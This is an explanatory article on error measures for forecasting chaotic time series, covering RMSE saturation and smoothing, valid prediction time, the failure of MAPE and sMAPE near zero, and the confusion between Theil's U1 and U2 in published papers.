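A user guide from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2015) derives the same √2 ceiling for forecasts that vary as much as the atmosphere. Their error can rise to 41 percent above that of a forecast based on the climatological average. The no-change forecast also reaches this ceiling. According to the guide, a good physics-based model must at some range become worse than the climatological average, but a forecast prepared for users should not.

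Beyond saturation, the MSE of an unbiased forecast is the variance of the series plus the variance of the forecast, so differences between models reflect only how much their forecasts vary. Durstewitz and colleagues argue that MSE becomes meaningless on chaotic series after a finite time. In their tests of very long forecasts, standard time-series models either diverged or flattened into a line, retaining none of the real dynamics. Yet a flat line at the long-run average would have a lower RMSE than a forecast that fluctuated realistically but no longer followed the series. For long horizons, Durstewitz and colleagues recommend comparing statistical properties instead, such as the distribution of values and the power spectrum, which shows how strongly the series fluctuates at each frequency.

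### A model that is right part of the time

Between the early horizons and saturation, some forecasts are still accurate while others no longer follow the true series. A simplified mixture shows why RMSE and MAE can lead to different conclusions at this stage. Suppose a share p of the model's forecasts is still exact, the rest are unrelated to the true values, and nobody can tell which are which.

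The exact forecasts, a share p of the total, add nothing to the error, so the model's MSE is (1 − p) · 2σ². This is below the mean forecast's MSE of σ² only if p exceeds 0.5. On the logistic map, the model's MAE is (1 − p) · 4/π², which is below the mean forecast's MAE of 1/π only if p exceeds 1 − π/4, or about 0.215. When p is between 0.215 and 0.5, the model therefore has a lower MAE but a higher RMSE than a constant forecast of 0.5.

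A third forecast has an even lower RMSE. When the model's forecast is F, the mean of the predictive distribution is pF + (1 − p) · 0.5, and forecasting this mean minimizes the expected squared error. With p = 0.4, this damped forecast moves only 40 percent of the way from 0.5 to F. Its MSE is (1 − p²)σ². The table compares it with the other two forecasts.

| Forecast, p = 0.4 | RMSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|
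| The model's own value | 0.387 | 0.243 |
| Damped toward 0.5 | 0.324 | 0.275 |
| Constant 0.5 | 0.354 | 0.318 |

The damped forecast is almost never exactly right, but it avoids the largest errors. This reduces squared error, but under absolute error the exact hits are worth more than avoiding large errors. The median of the predictive distribution minimizes expected MAE. For p = 0.4, the median is the model's own value if that value lies between 0.067 and 0.933, and otherwise the nearer of those two limits. A forecast chosen to minimize MAE therefore keeps most of the model's movements intact, while one chosen to minimize RMSE shrinks all of them.

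### Squared error favors smooth forecasts

The same shrinkage occurs whenever a forecast is only partly correlated with the outcome. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, show this for an outcome with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the forecast has mean 0, standard deviation a and correlation ρ with the outcome, then

MSE = a² + 1 − 2aρ.

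For a fixed positive ρ, the MSE is lowest at a = ρ, so the forecast should vary less than the real quantity whenever the correlation is below 1. The lowest MSE is 1 − ρ², compared with 2 − 2ρ for a forecast with realistic variability (a = 1). The realistic forecast beats the mean forecast only if ρ exceeds 0.5. The same threshold appeared in the mixture above because the correlation there is p. ECMWF also gives a correlation of 50 percent, measured on departures from the seasonal average, as the point where a forecast's RMSE equals that of the climatological average.

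Meteorologists call the underlying effect the double penalty. If a model correctly predicts a storm but puts it in the wrong place, squared error penalizes the forecast twice, once where the storm was and once where the model put it. A forecast with no storm is penalized only once. A forecast of a weak, spread-out storm can score better than either.

For a physics-based weather model this mainly complicates evaluation, because its equations keep producing realistic storms whatever the score. But a machine-learned model trained on MSE learns to smooth its forecasts. Subich and colleagues tracked temperature patterns with a wavelength of about 400 kilometers during the training of a version of GraphCast, a global weather model released in 2023. Early in training, the strength of these patterns in the forecasts fell to roughly their correlation with the real ones, as the formula predicts. It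 then rose slowly as the model got better at predicting them. Extending training to forecasts of up to 72 hours increased the smoothing at the longer horizons. In a 3.5-day forecast, the full GraphCast model made the February 2022 winter storm Eunice too weak.

Their remedy changes the training measure. For a single variable, the MSE above can be rewritten as

(a − 1)² + 2a(1 − ρ).

The first term penalizes the wrong amount of variability, and the second penalizes poor correlation. The factor a in the second term rewards smoothing because a weaker forecast is penalized less for being in the wrong place. Subich and colleagues replaced this factor with the larger of a² and 1, so shrinking the forecast below realistic variability brings no benefit and the best value of a is 1. They applied this change separately to patterns of each size and trained an existing GraphCast model further for about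 26 days of computing time on one GPU. The model's effective resolution, roughly the finest scale at which its forecasts still vary realistically, improved from 1,250 to 160 kilometers. Its forecasts of tropical cyclone strength and extreme surface winds also improved.

Smoothing can distort comparisons between models. At a correlation of 0.7, a forecast with the best damping has an RMSE about 8 percent lower than an equally correlated forecast with realistic variability, even though the two contain the same information. Part of a machine-learned model's lead over a physics-based one could therefore come from smoothing. Subich and colleagues report that GraphCast's developers also compared the models after optimal blurring, to show that GraphCast's advantage was not just a product of smoothing. Blurring both models' forecasts optimally before scoring them is a fair test of which contain more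 information about the future, but not of which give more realistic weather maps.

Whether smoothing is a fault depends on the use. According to ECMWF, too little variability is bad in a weather model but good in a single forecast prepared for end users, because it lowers the RMSE. ECMWF also warns that making a model more realistic can increase its measured errors. Its *Forecast Error Growth* illustrates the case for filtering with six successive forecasts for August 20, 2010. One, issued six days ahead, predicted a southwesterly gale over the British Isles, and the next two showed weaker winds. When features smaller than about 1,000 kilometers were removed, five of the six forecasts agreed much better. Averaging many forecasts from slightly different starting states filters more selectively, because it smooths most where the forecasts disagree most. However, the average can hide the risk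 of extreme weather, so ECMWF recommends publishing it with probabilities.

Switching from RMSE to MAE does not generally prevent smoothing. It did so in the mixture because the predictive distribution had a spike at the model's value. In the example of Subich and colleagues, the forecast and the outcome are normally distributed, so the predictive distribution is symmetric and the same damping minimizes both MAE and RMSE.

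### Valid prediction time

Many studies of chaotic systems measure how long a forecast stays accurate, which avoids averaging over saturated errors. The valid prediction time is the horizon at which the error first exceeds a chosen threshold, and it is usually expressed in Lyapunov times. Badel, Guégan and colleagues used an early version, the "prediction horizon", in *Comparison of Several Methods to Predict Chaotic Time Series*. They used thresholds of 1 and 5 percent and averaged the horizon over 500 runs of the Lorenz system.

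Smoothing a forecast does little to improve its valid prediction time. If the threshold is 0.3 standard deviations, a constant forecast of 0.5 is within the threshold of the logistic series only about 14 percent of the time, so its valid prediction time is usually one step.

The result depends strongly on the threshold. If an error starts at size e and grows at the average exponential rate, it reaches the threshold E after ln(E/e) Lyapunov times. Raising the threshold from 1 to 5 percent therefore adds ln 5, or about 1.6 Lyapunov times, without improving the model. To gain as much at a fixed threshold, a forecaster would have to cut the initial error to a fifth.

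Studies also differ in the error they compare with the threshold. Ko and colleagues use the RMSE across the system's variables at each moment, after normalization, with a threshold of 0.3. *Zero-Shot Forecasting of Chaotic Systems* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2024) uses the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) with a threshold of 30. At a single time step, sMAPE is the absolute error as a percentage of the average magnitude of the forecast and the actual value, and it ranges from 0 to 200.

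The earlier forecast that starts the logistic map at 0.2001 instead of 0.2 shows how these choices affect a single run. One step is 0.693 Lyapunov times.

| Threshold | First exceeded at step | Lyapunov times |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the standard deviation | 5 | 3.5 |
| 5% of the standard deviation | 8 | 5.5 |
| sMAPE of 20 or 30 | 10 | 6.9 |
| 30% of the standard deviation | 11 | 7.6 |

The valid prediction time of the same forecast ranges from 3.5 to 7.6 Lyapunov times. At step 10 the forecast is 0.249 and the actual value is 0.148. The error of 0.101 is just under 30 percent of the standard deviation, but the sMAPE is 51 because both values are fairly small. Raising the sMAPE threshold from 20 to 30 does not change the valid prediction time here, because the sMAPE jumps from 3 to 51 in one step. If the error grew smoothly and exponentially, the higher threshold would add ln 1.5, or about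 0.4, Lyapunov times.

That would be a large difference for the models in recent benchmarks. Zhang and Gilpin tested forecasting models on 135 chaotic systems with 20 starting points each. One was Chronos, a general-purpose model trained without data from such systems, and its largest versions had a valid prediction time of about 1 Lyapunov time. Lim, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?*, tested a method that forecasts by blending previously observed transitions. On the same collection of systems, they report an average valid prediction time above 1 Lyapunov time, using a stricter sMAPE threshold of 20.

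The stricter threshold makes that result look better than Chronos's, but the two figures are hard to compare because Zhang and Gilpin report a median and Lim and colleagues report an average. For Chronos, Zhang and Gilpin found that valid prediction times across 200 starting points were nearly exponentially distributed, with many short ones and a few lasting several Lyapunov times. The average of an exponential distribution is about 1.44 times its median, so a method with an average of 1.2 could have a median of only 0.83. Zhang and Gilpin also gave the models a longer history, with 512 past values at 30 per Lyapunov time (about 17 Lyapunov times), while Lim and colleagues used 312 at 100 per Lyapunov time (about 3).

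Noise limits the valid prediction time of even a perfect model. If the initial error is 10 percent of the standard deviation and the threshold is 30 percent, the formula gives ln 3, or about 1.1 Lyapunov times. With an initial error of 1 percent, it gives 3.4. Durstewitz and colleagues ran the Lorenz system three times from the same state, adding random noise to each run. With 10 percent noise, they considered prediction beyond one Lyapunov time hopeless, and they advise caution about claims of longer forecasts for noisy chaotic systems. Zhang and Gilpin simulate their benchmark systems without noise, so models may not achieve the same valid prediction times on real measurements.

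## Why can MAPE exceed 100 percent, and what happens near zero?

If the actual value is 1 and the forecast is 3, the error is twice the actual value and the absolute percentage error is 200 percent. MAPE averages these percentage errors, which have no upper limit, so it can exceed 100 percent. Subtracting MAPE from 100 to get an "accuracy" can therefore give a negative number.

When the actual values are positive, a non-negative forecast that is too low has an error of at most 100 percent, because it can miss by no more than the actual value. A forecast that is too high has no such limit. If the actual value is 1, a forecast of 0.1 has an error of 90 percent and a forecast of 10 has an error of 900 percent. With non-negative forecasts, an error above 100 percent therefore means that the forecast was more than double the actual value.

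Forecasters have argued for decades about whether to call MAPE asymmetric. *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on forecasting researcher Rob Hyndman's blog Hyndsight, traces the dispute to a 1985 book by Scott Armstrong. In 1993 Spyros Makridakis pointed out that a forecast of 100 for an actual value of 150 has a 33 percent error, while a forecast of 150 for an actual value of 100 has a 50 percent error. Goodwin and Lawton answered in 1999 that forecasts of 90 and 110 for an actual value of 100 both have a 10 percent error. Both observations are correct, because MAPE treats equal misses above and below the same actual value equally, but swapping the forecast and the actual value changes the result. Hyndman admits that *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, which he wrote with Anne Koehler, mistakenly said MAPE penalizes forecasts that are too low more heavily.

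### Series that cross zero

The 100 percent cap on the error of low forecasts disappears when a series can be negative. The x variable of the Lorenz system ranges between about −20 and 20 and changes sign whenever the path switches wings. If x is 0.1 and the forecast is −0.3, the forecast is too low by 0.4, which is 400 percent of the actual value. Any forecast with the wrong sign has an error above 100 percent, because the absolute error is the sum of the magnitudes of the forecast and the actual value. A constant forecast of zero has an error of exactly 100 percent, so it scores better than any forecast with the wrong sign, however small the miss.

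Actual values of exactly zero are worse, because dividing by them makes the percentage error infinite, or undefined if the forecast is also zero. Hyndman and Koehler found such zeros in two ordinary business series, the monthly returns on Disney shares and the monthly sales of a lubricant.

A logistic or Lorenz series recorded to many decimals will hardly ever contain an exact zero, so MAPE can almost always be calculated, but it may not converge to a stable value as the series gets longer.

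### Infinite expected MAPE on the logistic map

Suppose a forecast of the logistic map always misses by 0.001, an error of less than 0.3 percent of the standard deviation. Its percentage error at a value x is 0.1/x percent, so its expected MAPE depends on the average of 1/x. In terms of the angle φ, the integral of 1/x is −2 cot(φ/2), as in the calculation of the reweighted median. Since cot(φ/2) equals √((1 − x)/x), the values above a small cutoff c contribute

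(2/π) √((1 − c)/c), or about 2/(π√c),

to the average of 1/x. This grows without limit as c shrinks to zero. The expected MAPE is therefore infinite for an error of 0.001, and it would be infinite for an error of a billionth. Errors that shrink near zero do not remove the problem if some error remains when the actual value reaches zero.

A measured MAPE is always finite, but it tends to grow with the length of the test. The chance that a value lies at or below c is about (2/π)√c, so a test of N values contains on average one value at or below (π/(2N))², which is 0.00025 for N = 100. Using this as the cutoff in the formula above gives an average 1/x of 4N/π², or about 0.4N. The table gives the resulting rough figures for two forecasts.

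| Length of test | Level reached about once | MAPE, constant error of 0.001 | MAPE, constant forecast of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00025 | 4% | 2,000% |
| 1,000 | 0.0000025 | 40% | 20,000% |
| 10,000 | 0.000000025 | 400% | 200,000% |

MAPEs from individual tests vary widely around these figures because one very small actual value can outweigh all the others. In a test of 100 values, a single actual value of 0.00025 adds about 2,000 percentage points to the MAPE of a constant forecast of 0.5. The earlier five-value test included such a value, which is why its MAPE reached 40,600 percent. A longer test makes an RMSE more reliable, but it is also more likely to include a tiny value that inflates the MAPE. The MAPEs reported in two papers for equally good models, one tested on 100 values and the other on 10,000, could differ by a factor of a hundred.

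The constant forecast of zero has a MAPE of 100 percent however long the test is, and its expected MAPE is therefore lower than that of the forecast that misses by 0.001.

de Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues (2016), in *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models*, give the exact condition for a finite expected MAPE. Exact zeros must have probability zero. In addition, if one multiplies the probability of a value between 1/(k + 1) and 1/k by k and adds up the results for all k, the sum must be finite, and the same must hold for negative values. If either condition fails, every forecast other than zero has an infinite expected MAPE. In their examples, the condition fails if the chance of a positive value below ε is ε, and holds if that chance is ε². On the logistic map the chance is proportional to √ε, so small values are far too common.

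MAPE also fails on the Lorenz x variable, but less severely. A path that crosses zero at a steady speed spends a time proportional to ε within ε of zero, which is the borderline case in which the sum still diverges. The measured MAPE grows only roughly as the logarithm of the test length. A researcher could easily miss this growth in a test of ordinary size and mistake the measured MAPE for a stable property of the model.

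### MAPE depends on where zero lies

Adding 1 to every value of the logistic series and to every forecast changes none of the errors. MSE, RMSE, MAE and U2 all stay the same. But the actual values now lie between 1 and 2, and the mean forecast, now 1.5, has a percentage error of

100 × abs(cos φ)/(3 − cos φ).

After adding 1 to the series, the MAPE of the mean forecast, averaged over all angles, is about 23 percent. Before the shift, its expected value was infinite. Adding 10 instead of 1 reduces it to 3 percent. Subtracting 0.5 centers the series on zero, so the mean forecast is always zero and its MAPE is exactly 100 percent.

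*Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) considers MAPE relevant only for data with a true zero, which Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures lack. A forecast of 3°C for an actual 1°C has an error of 200 percent. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 37.4 and 33.8 degrees, and the error is 10.7 percent. In kelvins, which do start from a true zero, the error is 0.7 percent, and almost any weather forecast would look excellent. Measuring the error in degrees avoids this problem. *ChaosNexus* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a forecasting model trained on simulated chaotic systems, reports an MAE below 1°C for the model's five-day temperature forecasts for weather stations.

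Rescaling creates the same problem in data that originally had a meaningful zero. Before training a model, researchers often rescale a series to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting its minimum and dividing by its range. Suppose electricity demand varies between 300 and 500 megawatts. A forecast of 330 for an actual value of 320 has an error of about 3 percent. After rescaling, the forecast is 0.15, the actual value is 0.10 and the error is 50 percent. When demand is at its minimum, the rescaled value is zero and the percentage error is infinite or undefined. Standardizing, which subtracts the mean instead of the minimum, puts zero in the middle of the data. In both cases, researchers should convert the forecasts back to megawatts before computing MAPE. Hewamalage and colleagues report that papers at leading machine-learning venues regularly use MAPE on series for which it is clearly inadequate,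 because the researchers take it for a generic time-series measure.

### Dropping small values or setting a floor

The simplest fix is to average only the percentage errors whose actual values are above zero, as some forecasting software does. *Error measures* objects that this treats forecasts of 100 and 1,000 as equally good when actual demand is zero, even though producing 1,000 unneeded units is worse for a factory than producing 100.

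If a chaotic series has no exact zeros, the forecaster has to choose a cutoff c and drop the values below it. Another method keeps those values and divides each error by the actual value or by c, whichever is larger. The table gives the long-run result of both methods on the logistic map.

| Cutoff c | Constant 0.5, small values dropped | Constant 0.5, floor | Constant 0, floor |
|---|---|---|---|
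| 0.001 | 960% | 1,950% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 280% | 580% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 150% | 86% |

Dropping values below a cutoff c makes all the figures finite, but those for the constant forecast of 0.5 then depend mostly on c, and the choice of c can even reverse a ranking. A constant forecast of zero has a MAPE of 100 percent at any cutoff, so it beats the forecast of 0.5 with a cutoff of 0.01 and loses to it with a cutoff of 0.1, which discards 20 percent of the data. A researcher who chose the cutoff after seeing the results could therefore decide which forecast ranked higher.

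In published work, floors usually appear in symmetric MAPE (sMAPE), which divides each error by the average magnitude of the forecast and the actual value. *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) uses one for datasets that contain zeros, and Benziane, Lardeux and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction*, adopt it for sales of groceries and snacks. They replace the denominator with the larger of A + F + 0.1 and 0.6, where A and F are the magnitudes of the actual value and the forecast. (Taken literally, this also roughly halves the score, because the ordinary denominator is half of A + F.)

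For whole-number sales, this floor matters only when the actual value is zero and the forecast is below 0.5. On the logistic map, the floor would apply to an accurate forecast whenever the series is below 0.25, a third of the time. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that a threshold such as 0.5 cannot suit both a series that reaches 1,000 and one that stays between 0 and 1. Slawek Smyl has proposed a modified sMAPE for non-negative series that include both large values and many zeros. The practitioners' journal Foresight published it in 2025 with a commentary by Stephan Kolassa, who called for simulations of how any error measure behaves in different situations. The table above is a small example.

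### Weighted MAPE

Weighted MAPE is the MAE divided by the mean of the actual values, so a single tiny value cannot inflate it. On a positive series, it is also the average of the individual percentage errors, each weighted by its actual value, as *Error measures* explains. An error of 200,000 percent at a value of 0.00025 therefore gets very little weight.

On the logistic map, the long-run weighted MAPE is 64 percent for the constant 0.5, 83 percent for the no-change forecast and 100 percent for the constant zero. On a single test, weighted MAPE always ranks forecasts in the same order as MAE, because it divides every forecast's MAE by the same number. It can still exceed 100 percent, and it still depends on the zero point. Adding 1 to both the series and the constant 0.5 forecast lowers the 64 percent to 21 percent. On a series that crosses zero, the mean of the actual values may be close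 to zero, so the denominator has to be the mean of their absolute values.

The next table applies the repaired measures to the earlier five-value test.

| Forecast | MAPE | Weighted MAPE | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded map | 21% | 0.5% | 41% |
| Constant 0.5 | 40,600% | 70% | 88% |
| Constant 0 | 100% | 100% | 200% |
| No change | 81,300% | 123% | 121% |

Weighted MAPE is the most sensible measure here because it alone gives the rounded map's nearly perfect forecasts a small error. Almost all of the map's MAPE and sMAPE comes from step 13, where it forecast 0 and the actual value was 0.00025.

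### Symmetric MAPE

Symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) addresses the original complaint that MAPE changes when the forecast and the actual value are swapped. But it gives a larger error when a forecast is too low than when it is too high by the same amount. For an actual value of 10, *Error measures* calculates an sMAPE of 10.5 percent for a forecast of 9 and 9.5 percent for a forecast of 11, whereas the ordinary percentage error is 10 percent for both. Hewamalage and colleagues call sMAPE arguably even less symmetric than MAPE. Hyndman finds the argument unhelpful because whether symmetry matters depends on the problem.

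The name sMAPE also covers several formulas. Armstrong's version and the one used in a large forecasting competition in 2000 had no absolute values in the denominator, so they can be negative on series with negative values, as happened in Hyndman and Koehler's tests. The version with absolute values runs from 0 to 200. *Predicting Dynamics of Ultra-Large Complex Systems by Inferring Governing Equations* (2026) uses a version that runs from 0 to 1 to compare the coefficients of inferred equations with the true ones, and scores the predicted trajectories with ordinary MAPE and MSE. An sMAPE of 50 on the 0-to-200 scale is 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale.

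Studies of chaotic systems now widely use the 0-to-200 version of sMAPE. Liu and colleagues use it to score forecasts of about 9,300 simulated systems over 128 and 512 steps. *PathFM* (2026) uses four horizons from 64 to 512 steps on the same collection of 135 systems as Zhang and Gilpin, and *Predicting the Unpredictable* (2026) reports sMAPE at three horizons on four datasets. A benchmark with many systems needs a measure without units, and sMAPE is both unitless and always finite. In a test of 100 values, one value near zero can add at most 2 percentage points to sMAPE, compared with about 2,000 points to the MAPE of a constant forecast of 0.5. *Revisiting Day-ahead Electricity Price* (2024) recommends sMAPE because electricity prices close to zero dominate MAPE whatever the size of the absolute errors.

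The 200 percent cap keeps the total finite but gives odd results for individual values. If the actual value is zero, any nonzero forecast has an error of 200 percent, however close it is. The same happens whenever the forecast and the actual value have opposite signs, because the distance between them then equals the sum of their magnitudes. For the Lorenz x variable, a forecast of −0.01 for an actual value of 0.01 has the same 200 percent error as a forecast of −15 for an actual value of 15, although the first forecast is off by only a tiny fraction of the range.

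This can shorten a valid prediction time. Zhang and Gilpin forecast each variable of a system separately. If they also compute sMAPE separately for each variable, a forecast of x that crosses zero one step late immediately exceeds their threshold of 30, even if it follows the true path closely before and after.

Like MAPE, sMAPE depends on where zero lies. The table shows the mean forecast of the logistic map after adding a constant to both the series and the forecast.

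| Constant added | sMAPE of the mean forecast | Share of values at which sMAPE is below 30 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 200% | 0% |
| 0 | 77% | 20% |
| 1 | 22% | 79% |
| 10 | 3% | 100% |

With 10 added to the series, the error of a constant forecast at the mean never exceeds the threshold, so its valid prediction time is unlimited. With the series centered on zero, the same forecast gets the worst possible score. A forecast that no longer follows the series then scores better than the mean forecast, because it has the right sign half the time, although its RMSE is 41 percent higher. This advantage comes from the centering and disappears when the series moves away from zero, so it is not a dependable correction for RMSE's tendency to reward smooth forecasts. An average sMAPE over 135 systems therefore mixes the quality of the forecasts with the position of each variable relative to zero. Rankings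 of models on the same data are more reliable than the absolute figures, though variables that cross zero still influence them more than other variables do.

Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, concludes that sMAPE is "either unnecessary or dangerous" and that nobody should use it. Much of the argument concerns counts, such as daily sales of a slow-moving product. For counts, sMAPE rewards whole-number forecasts and, if zeros are frequent enough, a forecast of zero. Chaotic variables are rarely counts, but the fixed penalty at zero still applies to them, and the sign problem is more serious for them than for sales.

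A benchmark can remove units without dividing by each actual value. *Turning Time Series into Algebraic Equations* includes a measure that divides the MAE by the range of the test data, the difference between the largest and smallest actual values. Adding a constant to the series leaves this ratio unchanged, and values at or near zero cause no problem. However, the range depends on only two extreme values, which vary a lot between short tests.

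### When MAPE is sound

MAPE works well when a series has a meaningful zero and stays far above it. De Myttenaere and colleagues give the example of a contest in forecasting electricity consumption, and *Using the Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models* (2015) gives the example of prices for expensive goods. The percentage should also reflect what an error costs, as it does for many investments, where people measure gains and losses relative to the amount at stake, but not for a grid operator who has to replace every missing megawatt at the same price. Where MAPE makes sense, Hyndman prefers the original to the symmetric version. Otherwise, he recommends scaling the errors by those of a simple forecast.

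MAPE can be used on a chaotic series if the values stay well away from zero. For example, adding 10 to every value of the logistic series leaves it exactly as chaotic, and the MAPE of the shifted series is well behaved. But many popular test series take values at or near zero, including the x variable of the Lorenz system and sunspot numbers when the Sun is quiet.

A large gap between MAPE and weighted MAPE on the same positive data means that a few small actual values are determining the MAPE. For the mean forecast of the logistic map, both measures are 3.0 percent with 10 added to the series. With 1 added, MAPE is 23 percent and weighted MAPE is 21 percent. With nothing added, weighted MAPE is 64 percent, while MAPE is in the thousands of percent and rises with the length of the test. Even when the two agree closely, MAPE favors forecasts below the median.

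## What does Theil's U add, and which Theil's U is meant?

Theil's U is the name of two coefficients, which papers still confuse. Both divide RMSE by another quantity. The later one, U2, compares a forecast with the no-change forecast, which repeats the last observed value. How hard the no-change forecast is to beat depends on the series. On the logistic map a constant forecast beats it, while on a smooth series with many samples per cycle a fairly accurate model may not.

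### Theil's two coefficients

The first coefficient comes from Theil's 1958 book *Economic Forecasts and Policy*. With f(t) for the forecast of y(t), it is

U1 = RMSE / (√((1/N) Σ y(t)²) + √((1/N) Σ f(t)²)).

U1 divides the RMSE by the root mean square of the actual values plus that of the forecasts. The RMSE cannot exceed this sum, so U1 lies between 0 and 1.

The second comes from *Applied Economic Forecasting* (1966), in which Theil compared predicted changes with actual changes. If both changes start from the last observed value, the difference between them is the ordinary forecast error, and the actual change is the error of the no-change forecast. For one-step forecasts this gives

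U2 = √(Σ (y(t) − f(t))² / Σ (y(t) − y(t−1))²),

which is the ratio of the two RMSEs.

Economists often work with percentage changes, and some textbooks therefore divide every term by the previous actual value:

√(Σ ((y(t) − f(t))/y(t−1))² / Σ ((y(t) − y(t−1))/y(t−1))²).

The lecture notes *Measuring Forecast Accuracy* give this form but omit the squares, without which positive and negative errors would cancel. The division makes sense for an economy that grows steadily, where an error of $10 billion matters less each year. When a series approaches zero, the division inflates the error term as it does in MAPE, but one step later.

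The table gives the coefficients for the earlier test on steps 9 to 13 of the logistic map. The last column adds step 14, where the actual value is 0.00099 and the previous one is 0.00025.

| Forecast | U1 | U2 | Textbook U2 | Textbook U2 with step 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded map | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.91 |
| Constant 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 460 |
| Constant 0 | 1 | 0.97 | 1.43 | 1.39 |
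| No change | 0.51 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At step 14 the constant forecast of 0.5 is off by about 2,000 times the previous value, while the no-change forecast is off by only three times that value, because the map roughly quadruples small numbers. Including this step raises the textbook U2 of the constant forecast from 0.51 to 460, but the plain ratio of RMSEs rises only from 0.60 to 0.68. The rounded map forecasts 0 at step 14 and is off by only 0.001, yet its textbook U2 jumps to 0.91, as if it were hardly better than the no-change forecast. A longer test makes the problem worse, because the mean squared relative change on the map settles at 3 while the mean squared relative error of the constant forecast has an infinite expected value.

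### Why U1 can favor the worse forecast

Two 1973 papers, one by Bliemel and one by Granger and Newbold, criticized U1 and supported U2. Steve Cook's teaching case for the Economics Network, *Forecast Evaluation using Theil's Inequality Coefficients*, explains the main problem. If every forecast is zero, the numerator and denominator of U1 both equal the root mean square of the actual values. U1 is then 1, the worst possible score, even if the actual values are very close to zero.

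Cook illustrates this with two forecasts of ten values that alternate between −1 and 1. The first forecast is 0 in every period except the last, when it is a tenth of the actual value. The second is always three times the actual value.

| Measure | Mostly zero | Three times too large |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.98 | 4.00 |
| U2 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| U1 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

The mostly-zero forecast has the smaller error in every period, and MSE and U2 rank it first. U1 ranks it last. (Cook's table prints its U2 as 0.4967, but the data give 0.4947.)

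This happens because the forecasts appear in U1's denominator, so large forecasts lower the score. A forecast that is always k times the actual value, with k above 1, has a U1 of (k − 1)/(k + 1). That is 0.50 for k = 3, and it reaches the mostly-zero forecast's 0.96 only when k is 49.

The same effect changes which constant forecast scores best. Let μ be the mean of a positive series and A its root mean square. A constant forecast c then has

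U1² = 1 − 2c(A + μ)/(A + c)²,

which is lowest at c = A. On the logistic map the best constant under U1 is therefore 0.612 instead of the mean, 0.5. U1 is not consistent for the mean, although its numerator is the RMSE.

U1 also depends on where zero is. On the logistic map, the mean forecast has a long-run U1 of 0.32, and a forecast that has become unrelated to the series has 0.41. Subtracting 0.5 from the series and the forecasts leaves every error unchanged but reverses the ranking, with the mean forecast now at 1 and the unrelated forecast at 0.71. Researchers who standardize their data before computing U1 will see this reversal on any series.

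Theil also split the MSE into parts, and programs such as EViews report the shares alongside U1. One version is

MSE = (difference between the means)² + (σ_f − σ_y)² + 2(1 − ρ)σ_f σ_y,

where σ_f and σ_y are the standard deviations of the forecasts and the actual values, and ρ is the correlation between them. The usual advice is to look for small shares in the first two terms. Granger and Newbold objected that even an optimal forecast should vary less than the series, which is the shrinkage that squared error rewards. They preferred a version whose last two terms are (σ_f − ρσ_y)² and (1 − ρ²)σ_y². Its middle term vanishes when the forecast has the best amount of damping. For Cook's mostly-zero forecast, the middle term accounts for 96 percent of the MSE in the first version and 9 percent in the second.

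### Mislabeled coefficients in recent papers

Textbooks have helped keep the two coefficients confused because some cover only one, which could easily lead readers to believe that there is a single Theil's U. According to the Economics Network, a well-known 1997 textbook by Pindyck and Rubinfeld presents only U1, and a 1998 textbook by Makridakis and colleagues discusses only U2.

*Non-linear Phillips Curve for India* (Pratap, Pawar and Sengupta, 2025) forecasts Indian inflation with several machine-learning models. It reports a "Theil's U2" and describes it as a comparison with a no-change forecast, but the formula it gives is U1. The results confirm this, because the no-change forecast scores 0.09 one quarter ahead, where its U2 would be exactly 1. The best model at that horizon has an RMSE of 1.05 against 0.94 for no change, so its U2 is 1.12, and every other model in the comparison does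 worse. Its reported score is 0.10, which would be excellent if it were a U2. Four quarters ahead, the mislabeling obscures a real improvement over no change. The best model has an RMSE of 0.87 against 2.09, so its U2 is 0.42, but the table shows 0.08 for the model and 0.20 for no change.

Agyemang, Rodrigo and Agbenyeavu (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Traditional and Deep Learning Time Series Architectures*, forecast influenza cases. They give the correct name and formula for U1 but treat values of 1 or more as a sign of poor fit. U1 cannot exceed 1, so almost no model would be judged a poor fit by this threshold.

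Patel, Bolla and colleagues (2023) use a third formula in *Comparative Study of Predicting Stock Index Using Deep Learning Models*, a study of an Indian stock index. They divide the sum of squared errors by the sum of squared changes in the model's own forecasts, and take no square root. They too treat 1 as the level of a random model. A smooth forecast barely changes from one step to the next, so the denominator is tiny, and their reported values run as high as 94,228. On the logistic map, a forecast that no longer tracked the series but had the same dynamics would score 1 on this formula, while the mean forecast, which never changes, would score infinity.

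Readers can detect most of these errors by checking the coefficient reported for the no-change forecast. If it is not 1, the coefficient is not U2. If the paper gives the RMSEs of both the model and the no-change forecast, dividing the first by the second gives the correct U2.

### What the comparison with no change adds

U2 always ranks forecasts on the same test in the same order as RMSE. But it also shows whether the best forecast is any good, which is hard to judge from RMSE alone without knowing the series. Its benchmark needs no model or fitting, so nobody can weaken it by tuning it badly.

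Dividing by a benchmark also accounts for how hard a series is to forecast. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, proposed dividing a forecast's MSE by the MSE of an extrapolation from the series' own past, and noted that Theil's index is the special case in which the extrapolation is no change. They compared business forecasts of the American economy from 1953 to 1963. One group of forecasters had a slightly smaller percentage error for consumer spending than for industrial production, with RMSEs of about 3.4 and 4.0 percent of the average level. But consumer spending grew so smoothly that extrapolation forecast it much better than the group did. Converted from MSE to RMSE, the group's ratio to the extrapolation was 1.69 for consumer spending and 0.63 for industrial production.

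Mincer and Zarnowitz used a regression on past values as their benchmark. They chose it over the no-change forecast because that forecast uses only the latest value, and does not use even that optimally. Their objection is important for chaotic series, where the no-change forecast can be a very weak benchmark.

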